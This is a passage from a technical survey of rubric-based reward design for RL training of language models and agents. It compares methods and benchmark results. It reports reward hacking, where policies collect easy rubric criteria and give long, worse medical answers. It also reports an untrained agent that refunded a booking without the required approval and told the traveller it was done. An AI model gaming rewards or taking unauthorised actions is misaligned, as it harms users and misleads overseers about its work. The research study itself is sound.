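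The largest improvement on JudgeBench came from showing the rubric writer some sample responses before any criteria were split, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 23.9 points. Splitting and filtering the criteria then added 3.2 points, while the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With only 350 pairs, the 3.2-point gain could be due to chance, but the same step added 6.5 points on PPE, which is far too large a gain to be due to chance.

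The choice of sample responses affected accuracy more than how long the splitting continued. With equal weights, accuracy was 70.0% when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 54.3% when they came from GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Accuracy stayed between 66.3% and 70.0% as the stopping point varied from 5 to 20 rejected proposals, with no steady trend.

Shen and colleagues report that RRD raised the Qwen model's reward during training by up to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Those percentages come from different rubrics, so scores on two separate benchmarks are better evidence. Splitting and filtering criteria added 2.1 points on BiGGen Bench and 0.8 on HealthBench-Hard over rubrics written with sample responses. Adjusting the weights for correlation added another 1.5 and 1.6 points, respectively. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar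 pattern. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

Shen and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, which makes larger updates when scores are more spread out, so part of the gain may come from larger updates. An experiment that adjusted the learning rate for each rubric could separate the effect of update size from that of the rubric itself.

Splitting criteria can also drop what the user most wanted. One user wanted a sales email for a website-speed service and asked for it to be as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one had 30, which called for statistics, case studies, an analogy and the technical methods used. It had no word limit, only a vague criterion about concise language, so a policy trained on it would learn to write long emails. Two of the criteria rewarded the same thing, a mention of search rankings, despite the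 filter for repetition.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can pick up quirks of the sample responses, and rely on the filters and the stopping rule to limit this. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a later method that uses the equal-weight version of RRD as a baseline, instead stops when the rubric has stayed unchanged for five rounds, with a maximum of ten rounds.

### Generic, task-specific and harder criteria

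How specific criteria should be to each task is a separate question from how many there should be. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards on the same questions with the same GRPO setup. They had a model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric. The rubrics average 10.9 criteria, about three of which subtract points for errors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on seven benchmarks.

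| Reward | IFEval | HealthBench | WritingBench | Average of all seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 34.2 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Generic criteria | 45.7 | 46.0 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Task-specific criteria | 54.9 | 41.5 | 38.2 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 10.5 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 46.3 | 52.2 |

The generic criteria were the same for every question and covered qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Task-specific criteria had the best overall average, but only because of IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions on things like length and format. Without IFEval, the averages for all four rewards were within 0.7 points of one another, and generic criteria were slightly ahead.

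The results on individual benchmarks are clearer than the averages. Task-specific criteria beat generic ones by 9.2 points on IFEval but did worse by 4.5 points on HealthBench, and in both cases the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Li, Bao and colleagues attribute the IFEval result to the variety of the instructions, which a fixed list can't anticipate. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because HealthBench itself grades each conversation with criteria written for that conversation. Specific criteria drawn from a single web document may reward that document's particular facts and miss other things a doctor would look for. The intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation, but Li, Bao and colleagues did not repeat the training.

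In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed how demanding the criteria were. Several strong models each write a rubric for a question, and another step merges the rubrics. A model then reads two of the best responses and adds criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles unusual inputs efficiently. The full dataset has about 110,000 questions, and those in medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each. Even the largest Qwen3 model scores only about 0.6 on it, so the rewards leave room for improvement.

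To test the rubrics, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, using either the original rubrics or regenerated ones. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the originals and 62.1 with the new ones, the largest effect of changing rubrics in any of these training experiments. But the new rubrics were written by several stronger models and were probably longer, so the comparison can't show how much the harder criteria contributed.

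The judge also made a substantial difference. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared judges in training on medical tasks, HealthBench scores ranged from 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge to 66.4 with a 235-billion-parameter one. A better judge can therefore raise scores about as much as a better rubric, so an experiment on one must hold the other fixed.

### Number, specificity and discriminating power

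How specific a criterion is does not determine how well it separates attempts. Most of these experiments changed at least two of the three properties together.

| Comparison | Number of criteria | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| DR-Rubric, four sizes | 5–8 to 40–50 requested | Range of topics |
| DR-Rubric, Gemini's rubrics or the policy's | About the same | Author and content |
| ARBOR or question-specific rubrics | 2 or 5–10 | Specificity, selection for discriminating power, scoring method |
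| RRD or rubrics written with sample responses | About 20 or 7 | Specificity, selection for discriminating power, filters |
| RRD, adjusted or equal weights | The same | Only the weights |
| ARES, task-specific or generic criteria | 10.9 or a fixed list | Specificity |
| RubricHub or the original rubrics | Probably more | Authors, difficulty |

The evidence for a causal effect is weakest for the number of criteria. DR-Rubric's size test comes closest to varying the number alone, but its results were uneven and came from single runs. ARBOR improved on plain GRPO with only two criteria at a time. ARES shows that the effect of specificity depends on the test.

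Discriminating power has the best support, but no experiment isolates its effect. ARBOR and RRD both select criteria that discriminate well and improved training, though other parts of each method could explain some of the gain. The best-controlled comparison, between RRD's two sets of weights, shows that correlated criteria should get less weight, but it doesn't show what the criteria themselves contribute.

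The methods also use different responses to measure how well a criterion discriminates. ARBOR uses the policy's own rollouts, RRD uses responses from GPT-4o and Gemini, and RubricHub uses two of the best responses it has. A small policy may never satisfy a criterion that separates two excellent responses. If so, the criterion adds nothing to effective resolution until the policy improves.

*RARE* (2026) describes a method for training a policy to write screenplays. During training, a model reads recent rollouts and sorts the skills they show into those the policy has mastered, those it can't yet reach and those at its current limit. The model then rewrites the criteria to focus on the skills at the policy's limit, without changing the number of criteria, their order or the points for each. Comparing this with a fixed rubric of the same length could isolate the effect of the criteria's discriminating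 power from that of their number.

An even simpler test could use one long rubric and a fixed judge. One training run would use all the criteria, another would use ten chosen at random, and a third would use the ten whose scores vary most across the policy's own rollouts. If the third run matched the first, most of the effort of writing and grading with the longer rubric would have been unnecessary. Each run would need several random seeds, since differences of 2 points are common in this work and single runs can't show whether they are real.

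## Training runs on agent tasks with coarse and fine rewards

Most of the controlled experiments trained models to write answers. Developers have also trained agents on tasks much like those in benchmarks, with rewards ranging from a single pass-or-fail check to dozens of criteria. Scores rose in all these runs, including the one with the coarsest reward. The runs differ in what was needed to make each reward work.

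### A pass-or-fail check of the final records

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a simulated workplace in which an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools to look up and change records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe 507 benchmark tasks for it in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support. When the conversation ends, a program runs several checks on the records and multiplies the results:

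$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

Each $c_i$ is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so the product *V* is 1 only if every check passes. The checks test for missing changes, wrong changes, and changes the agent should not have made. In 30 tasks, they also include yes-or-no criteria for the agent's final message. *V* is the only reward, and the agent receives it at the end of the task.

Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on this reward for 50 steps of GRPO, using tasks from outside the benchmark. The company's post, *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), reports that the number of benchmark tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The last row of the table is based on the other results, which are given in a summary on a Korean developer forum, PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026).

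| 507 tasks, 20 attempts at each | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed on every attempt | 38 | 107 |
| Share of all attempts that passed | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |
| Tasks with both passes and failures | 415 | 339 |

In one task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model changed the room and refunded the money without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20. One of those 20 still scored 0 under the all-pass rule, the same as an unauthorised refund, because another record was wrong.

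The model became more reliable, but the number of tasks it passed at least once fell by 7. Microsoft's researchers interpret this as sharpening, in which training concentrates the model on approaches that already worked some of the time. A pass-or-fail reward makes this likely because GRPO can reinforce only successes that appear among the rollouts.

### Choosing tasks the policy sometimes solves

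The coarse reward worked partly because of how Microsoft chose the training tasks. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and kept the 187 tasks with both successes and failures. On such tasks, the rollouts in a group are less likely to all get the same reward, so a finer reward can add less.

This is the strongest evidence that a coarse reward can be enough, but it applies only to tasks that passed the filter. Microsoft also chose the tasks before training and kept the same set as the policy improved. Over those 50 steps, the share of benchmark tasks with mixed results fell from 82% to 67%, so a much longer run would probably need a new selection of tasks.

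Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Microsoft released 39 sample tasks but not the 187 it trained on. PyTorchKR also points out a disagreement about how far the gains transferred. Microsoft's Hugging Face post called the benchmark a test outside the training distribution, whereas the code's documentation described it only as new tasks in the same kinds of workflow.

A pass-or-fail reward also needs to exclude failures that the agent didn't cause. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* states that ThinkingBox reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed tasks. If a server crash counted as a 0, GRPO would make the agent less likely to repeat what it had been doing.

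AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, used a similar filter for command-line tasks, keeping those that its model solved 10 to 80% of the time. Its reward was 80% correctness on the individual tests and 20% efficiency, to favour the quicker of several successful rollouts. But if every rollout in a group passes all the tests, the whole update depends on speed, and the efficiency term's small weight doesn't shrink the update because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

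Filtering is harder when the policy rarely succeeds. Surge AI had this problem with its Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon tasks, which typically take 25 to 40 or more turns with spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other tools. Programs grade the final state against several criteria, so the reward can be either pass-or-fail or the share of criteria met. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, passed at least once in four attempts on 16.8% of the training tasks. A smaller model with 35 billion parameters did so on only 2.4%.

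When the reward changed from pass-or-fail to the fraction of criteria met, the percentage of tasks on which at least one of the larger model's four attempts earned a reward rose from 16.8% to 82.7%. This overstates the gain in training signal, because four attempts that meet the same 6 of 10 criteria all earn a reward but still tie. Attempts also tie when none of them earns a reward, so at least 83% of groups of four would have tied under the pass-or-fail reward, compared with at least 17% under partial credit.

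Surge AI also reports that the average reward per task rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The 0.30 figure can't be an average over the same tasks and attempts, because the average of a pass-or-fail reward can't exceed the share of tasks with at least one success, which was 0.168.

To deal with the sparse reward, Surge AI also added a stage of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example attempts, before reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages raised scores by 17.3 percentage points on held-out tasks of the same kind, 9.6 on the public Toolathlon benchmark, 5.3 on tau2-bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, a test of function calling. The post shows that partial credit provided a reward on more tasks, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from partial credit, because the gains include the effect of fine-tuning and Surge AI doesn't report a final score for a model trained with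 the pass-or-fail reward.

### Five scores for a replicated figure

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) uses a much smaller rubric for work that resembles PaperBench. Its task set, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers, with 242 of the tasks used for training. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has one hour to reproduce that figure on a seventh of a GPU. Most of the original experiments don't fit within those limits, so the agent must design a faithful smaller version.

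Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, and the policy never sees the rubric. The rubric covers five dimensions: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent acted honestly. The judge, GPT-5.5 running as a coding agent, has ten minutes to inspect the files and may rerun the code. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the grade is the average of the five scores.

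During training, three separate runs of the judge grade every rollout, and the reward is the mean of their grades. Falck and colleagues wanted low variance between these runs because reinforcement learning on long tasks without an automatic check tends to become unstable, and they count noisy rewards among the causes. In GRPO, what matters is the noise relative to the real differences within a group. If the true scores of the rollouts have variance σ² and one run of the judge adds independent noise with variance τ², then with *m* runs the noise accounts for this share of the variance:

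$$\frac{\tau^2/m}{\sigma^2+\tau^2/m}$$

If noise and real differences are equally large, one run gives a noise share of 50%, three runs give 25% and eight give 11%. Falck and colleagues measured the share on 16 groups of rollouts from late in training. A simpler judge with the same instructions for every task needed eight runs to match the rubric judge's noise share after three. By the formula, the simpler judge's noise was about 2.7 times as large as the rubric judge's, relative to the real differences.

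PaperBench's judge gives an average of 416 pass-or-fail verdicts per submission, one for each leaf of the rubric, while Replica's gives 15 graded scores, five in each of three runs. For a training step of 80 rollouts, Replica needs 1,200 scores, and rubrics of PaperBench's size would need about 33,000 verdicts. Broad dimensions also suit tasks where the agent must redesign the experiment, because an agent that sensibly reduced the scale would fail a rubric that listed every configuration in the paper. But a score of 0.6 for "tests what the paper describes" doesn't identify a particular mistake, as a failed leaf would.

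Repeated runs also do not remove consistent errors. If the judge always favours polished figures, the noise measure counts that preference as a real difference between rollouts. Falck and colleagues compared the rubric judge and the simpler judge with expert rankings, on tasks chosen because the two judges disagreed most about them. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, two draws of the rubric judge agreed with each other at 0.66, and two draws of the simpler judge at 0.46. Agreement with the experts was far lower, at 0.19 for the rubric judge and 0.15 for the simpler one, though the experts agreed with one another at only 0.30. The rubric improved consistency far more clearly than it improved agreement with the experts.

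The trained agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that uses OpenAI's Codex as a tool for writing code. Before training, the same model with the same tool scored lowest of the agents tested. After training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks used in training and on 60% of 68 test tasks from other sciences. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback barely narrowed its gap with Faraday.

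The same judge supplied both these scores and the training reward, so part of Faraday's lead could reflect the judge's preferences. Experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases where the judge had already given Faraday a large advantage. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this result can't show whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

### Rewards with ten to forty criteria

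Surge AI's two training runs with expert rubrics used many more criteria. Mehta and colleagues divide the criteria for a task into required, bonus and penalty criteria, and define the reward as

$$r = \bar{s}_{\text{req}} + \alpha\,\bar{s}_{\text{bonus}} - \beta\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{pen}})$$

where each $\bar{s}$ is the share of criteria of that type that the attempt satisfies. The intention is for bonus criteria to add reward without punishing omissions, and for penalty criteria to punish violations without rewarding mere avoidance. GRPO removes this distinction. The penalty term equals $\beta\,\bar{s}_{\text{pen}} - \beta$, and the constant −β is the same for every rollout of a task, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is an ordinary weighted sum.

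In the ComplexConstraints run, all criteria were required. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The share of criteria met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% that a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger reached without this training. Pass rates also rose on two instruction-following tests that other groups built, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge.

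These were single replies, not agent tasks, and Mehta and colleagues caution that the results come from one training run. In that run, though, partial credit worked where an all-pass reward would almost certainly have failed, because the untrained model would hardly ever have met every criterion of a prompt.

The CoreCraft run trained GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, for one pass over the 1,000 training tasks in the simulated computer-parts company, with 16 rollouts per task.

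| Benchmark | GLM 4.6 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Transfer to Toolathlon is the most interesting of these results because its tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, have little to do with customer support. However, the benchmark has only 108 tasks, so the gain amounts to about seven tasks. The run doesn't show that the agent needed partial credit, since an all-pass reward might also have worked. GLM 4.6 already passed a quarter of the held-out tasks, and if every training task were equally difficult, only about 1% of groups of 16 attempts would tie. The actual figure would be higher because difficulty varies.

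In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce office documents. They generated 4,000 tasks from web pages and real public files, with rubrics averaging 15.3 items. They trained the model to imitate examples from Claude Opus 4.5 on 3,000 of the tasks and used the other 1,000 for GRPO. The reward was the rubric score divided by the maximum possible score, or 0 if the agent produced no file.

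The judge used for training is simpler than the one used for testing. The test judge is an agent that opens the files with tools, which was considered too slow for training. The training judge receives page images of the finished documents, plus the values and formulas of any spreadsheets, and grades them without tools. It can't rerun an analysis or investigate a suspicious number, but it can check the documents' content and formatting.

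| Stage | GDPval, office files | GDPval, other files | GDPval, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 37.8 | 32.4 |
| After imitation | 45.9 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| After GRPO | 51.5 | 48.9 | 51.0 |

Of the model's 18.6-point gain on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, 5.7 points (about 30%) came from GRPO with the rubric reward and the rest from imitation. The test scores came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different and more thorough judge than the one used in training, so the improvement is not just the result of fitting to the training judge. On OfficeQA, which tests questions about documents, the model's score rose from 2.2% to 14.8% over both training stages.

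### One score for a trajectory of many steps

Mehta and colleagues attribute their rubrics' success partly to detailed feedback about which aspects of a task went wrong. The judge produces that information, but the weighted sum reduces it to one number before the update, and basic GRPO then applies one advantage to the whole rollout.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports a test in which a model judged each step of 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and among those with a wrong answer, 49.9% were right. A single score for the whole solution would encourage those wrong steps and discourage those right ones. Agents probably have a similar problem, since an agent may search well for an hour and then save the wrong file.

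Their method has a judge link each criterion to one step. It then compares the rubric reward for each step with the reward for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts of the problem, and adds the result to the usual advantage for a correct answer. Compared with a single rubric score, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training collapsed without the comparison across rollouts. That comparison is hard to apply to agents, because the third step may be a search in one rollout and an edit in another.

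### How DRACO divides the verdict

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares whole rollouts, then redistributes each rollout's advantage among its own steps. The method is meant for tasks with no automatic check of success, so the training reward comes entirely from a judge, GPT-5.4.

For each task, the judge proposes criteria from the instructions, then adds more after reading each of six rollouts. The system merges the proposals and removes any criterion that every rollout passed. For each remaining criterion, the judge decides whether a rollout passed, failed or didn't face the issue, and cites the steps responsible. With *p* passes and *f* failures, the rollout's reward is

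$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

If the same criteria apply to every rollout, this reward is a rescaled share of criteria met, and GRPO computes the same advantages from either.

DRACO's next calculation gives each step a quality score $Q_j$, the share of the criteria citing it that the rollout passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight $w_j$ of a step is $Q_j$ if the rollout's advantage *A* is zero or positive and $1-Q_j$ if it is negative. Each token in step *j* then gets the advantage

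$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and *N* is the number in all steps together. Added up over all the tokens, these advantages equal *A* × *N*, the same total as in basic GRPO.

In the sales task described at the start, for example, rollout A met four of six criteria but did not remove duplicates, and its advantage was +0.63. Suppose it took four steps and the judge cited them as shown in the table below. The last column shows what would happen if the same rollout had been in a stronger group and had an advantage of −0.63.

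| Step | Tokens | Criteria citing it | Quality | Advantage per token, *A* = +0.63 | Advantage per token, *A* = −0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks through the files | 200 | None | 0.78 | +0.79 | −0.79 |
| Writes the script | 500 | 1 passed, 2 failed | 0.33 | +0.14 | −0.95 |
| Runs it and saves the table | 100 | 2 passed | 1.00 | +2.03 | 0 |
| Writes the memo | 200 | 1 passed | 1.00 | +1.02 | 0 |

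Basic GRPO would give each of the 1,000 tokens an advantage of +0.63 or −0.63. DRACO instead reinforces the faulty script only slightly when the advantage is positive, and assigns it three quarters of the penalty when the advantage is negative. It never makes a bad step less likely in a rollout with a positive advantage, because the weights can't be negative. The step that runs the script gets the largest advantage per token, mainly because it is short.

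This depends on the judge citing the right steps. If the agent saw the duplicates while looking through the files and ignored them, the error began in that first step, not in the script. And if the judge attributed the wrong totals to the memo, the update would discourage a step that was fine.

### What the step-level method added

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and changed only the reward between runs. The table shows average success rates on AppWorld's normal test set (168 tasks), its challenge set (417 tasks with unfamiliar apps), and a banking version of tau-bench (97 tasks), which was not used in training.

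| Reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | tau-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Pass-or-fail result of AppWorld's tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric, one score | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, divided among steps | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Changing rubric, one score | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| DRACO: changing rubric, divided among steps | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
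| DRACO with the policy's own model as judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

Training with the pass-or-fail reward improved the score on the normal test set by 10.6 points, two thirds of DRACO's gain. This reward had a good starting point because the untrained model already solved most of these tasks. Replacing the pass-or-fail reward with a fixed rubric and a single score added about 1 point.

Dividing the verdict among steps helped on all three test sets only when the rubric changed with the rollouts, adding 3.2 points on the normal set, 2.2 on the challenge set and 0.7 on tau-bench. With a fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the normal set but lowered scores by 1.1 on the challenge set and 0.7 on tau-bench. This may be because criteria written after reading the rollouts describe particular mistakes, which the judge can match to particular steps.

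The results for reliability are mixed too. On the normal set, the share of tasks solved in all three evaluation runs was 72.8% with DRACO and 63.3% with the pass-or-fail reward. On the challenge set, the fixed rubric with one score did best at 45.6%, ahead of DRACO's 43.9%. On tau-bench, the pass-or-fail reward led DRACO by 9.3% to 8.6%, a difference of less than one task. Gandhi and colleagues averaged scores over the last three checkpoints of training, which reduces evaluation noise but not the variation between training runs.

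They also trained an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and its success rate on the normal set rose from 35.7% to 62.9%. SALT, another method for assigning credit to steps, reached 66.2% with the same model using AppWorld's own success tests. Step-level credit therefore doesn't require a rubric, and a reliable pass-or-fail check may be the better source of it when one exists.

Falck and colleagues divide credit more directly. Their judge assigns a weight to each turn of a rollout, and they scale the weights to keep the total size of the update the same. Unlike DRACO's, these weights don't come from verdicts on separate criteria, so the method works with only five broad scores. Falck and colleagues say the weights helped keep training stable, but also cite a similar earlier attempt that had negative results.

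### Grading each step and grouping criteria

A judge can also grade steps as the agent takes them. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to write a rubric for each step and predict a reward for the action taken. It keeps updating this model on the agent's new rollouts so that the criteria change as the agent improves. On three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, both open models tested gave exactly correct answers more often when trained with ARCO than with rewards based on outcomes, whole-rollout rubrics or other step scores.

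DRACO and ARCO both adapt their criteria during training. DRACO's judge has access to the finished rollout, including how each step turned out, and the method divides credit without an extra model. ARCO can grade a step on its own merits even if the rollout later fails, but it must train the rubric model and score every step. This takes little compute for a question with a few searches and much more for a task with 50 tool calls. Gandhi and colleagues also object that grading every step ties a method to one definition of a step. ARCO's tests cover only question answering, so the two methods have no results on the same tasks.

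In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (October 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues keep more of the rubric's structure without grading steps. They sort the criteria for science questions into broader abilities that recur across questions, such as using evidence. They compare rollouts on each criterion separately and average the results within each ability, then across abilities. An ability with ten criteria therefore counts no more than one with two, much as branch weights work in a hierarchical rubric.

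The method then finds the policy's weakest ability and gives it extra influence on the advantages. For example, if the policy is weakest at using evidence, the adjustment can put an answer that uses evidence much better ahead of one that is slightly better overall. The method rejects the adjustment if it would reverse the order of two answers that the overall score and the weak ability rank the same way. If the policy almost never shows the ability, the method also guides some of the rollouts towards it, because changing how credit is divided can't reinforce behaviour that no rollout contains.

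Scores rose by up to 7.4 points over the untrained model. The method determines which criteria should count, but unlike DRACO, it assigns credit to the whole response rather than to individual steps. On a long agent task, it would therefore give a search and a badly chosen edit the same advantage.

### Comparing the runs

| Run | Policy | Tasks for reinforcement learning | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
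| ThinkingBox | Qwen3.8-27B | 187 | All checks pass | 51.7% → 60.8% of attempts |
| Replica | Qwen3.6-27B | 242 | Average of five scores | Beat two stronger models on 60% of test tasks |
| ComplexConstraints | Qwen3-4B | About 900 | Share of 10–40 criteria | 57.9% → 73.4% of criteria |
| CoreCraft | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | Share of criteria | 25.4% → 36.8% of tasks |
| Agent-R² | Qwen3-4B | 1,000 | Rubric of about 15 items | 45.3 → 51.0 on GDPval |
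| DRACO | Qwen3.6-27B | 90 | Rubric divided among steps | 69.4% → 85.3% of tasks |

These gains don't show which reward works best. DRACO's 16-point gain and ThinkingBox's 9-point gain come from different models, tasks and lengths of training, and ComplexConstraints measures the percentage of criteria met rather than tasks finished. The number of training tasks doesn't explain the differences in gains, since the run with the fewest tasks had the largest gain in tasks solved.

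The table also can't show whether ThinkingBox would have done better with partial credit. Li, Ko and colleagues provide each check's result as a separate reward, so Microsoft could train the same model on the share of checks passed. Comparing the two rewards on only the 187 selected tasks would favour pass-or-fail, because the filter removed the tasks where partial credit could help most. Partial credit might do harm in cases like the hotel booking, where an agent could break the policy and still earn points for correct records.

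DRACO's experiments come closest to a fair comparison of coarse and fine rewards on an agent task, but the rewards differed in source as well as detail. The pass-or-fail reward came from AppWorld's tests, while the rubric rewards drew on GPT-5.4, which could add knowledge that the tests don't contain. When Qwen3.6-27B served as its own judge instead, DRACO's lead over the pass-or-fail reward on the normal test set shrank from 5.3 points to 1.1.

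## When a policy learns to collect easy criteria

Most of the fine-grained rewards in these training runs add up scores on separate criteria, so a policy can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones. This is called compensation, and it can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

### How easy criteria offset an essential one

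Suppose a rubric for the sales task gives correct totals a weight of 3 and each of six easier criteria a weight of 1. Attempt X gets the totals right but presents them badly, while attempt Y gets the totals wrong but meets all the easier criteria.

| Criterion (weight) | Group | Attempt X | Attempt Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals match the reference (3) | Result | met | not met |
| Memo lists the input files (1) | Result | met | met |
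| Memo explains the calculation (1) | Result | met | met |
| Memo has a title (1) | Presentation | not met | met |
| Memo states the period (1) | Presentation | not met | met |
| Table has column headings (1) | Presentation | not met | met |
| Memo mentions limits of the data (1) | Presentation | not met | met |
| Score as a weighted sum | | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Score if each group must hold together | | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

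Attempt Y has the higher weighted sum, so GRPO would make the policy more likely to produce work with wrong totals. Raising the weight of the totals to 5 would put X ahead, but adding two more easy criteria that only Y meets would put Y back ahead.

The last row uses conjunctive grouping, in which an attempt earns a group's full weight if it meets all the criteria in that group and nothing otherwise. Y now earns nothing for listing the files and explaining the calculation, because its totals are wrong. It still gets 0.44 for presentation, because the reward is the sum of the group scores.

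Grouping changes what a policy gains by improving on one criterion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion *i*. Under a weighted sum, raising $p_i$ pays in proportion to the criterion's weight, however hard the criterion is. For criteria that must hold jointly, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study that mainly concerns medical answers, derives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell} W_\ell}\prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

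where $I_k$ is the group that contains criterion *i*, $W_k$ is the group's total weight, and the policy meets each criterion independently. The product is the probability that the rest of the group holds.

In a group of four equally weighted criteria, if the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, improving on the fourth raises the expected reward 2.9 times as much as it would under the sum. If the policy meets them only half the time, the same improvement raises it half as much as under the sum, or a sixteenth as much in a group of eight. Grouping therefore favors finishing groups the policy has nearly completed, but gives a weak policy little reward for improving on a single criterion.

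### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions from RubricHub. Training used 300 steps of GRPO, and most runs were repeated with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the trained models two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

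| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
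| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model answered the five-word message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of these is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. The full method, ProRubric, has a model sort a checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, still leaving the model well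 below its untrained score.

In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum collapsed early, falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Under ProRubric it was still 50.3 after 50 steps, but it had fallen to 35.3 by the end.

The researchers argue that length is not the cause, because answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, which weakens the test. Runs with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy don't settle the question. With a medium penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness with answers of 4,900 characters, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 with answers of 12,300 characters. A stronger penalty cut the weighted sum's answers to 4,100 characters and raised its appropriateness to 49.3, about level with ProRubric at a similar length. But its coverage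 was 28.4, compared with ProRubric's 30.5, so it had learned less from the rubrics.
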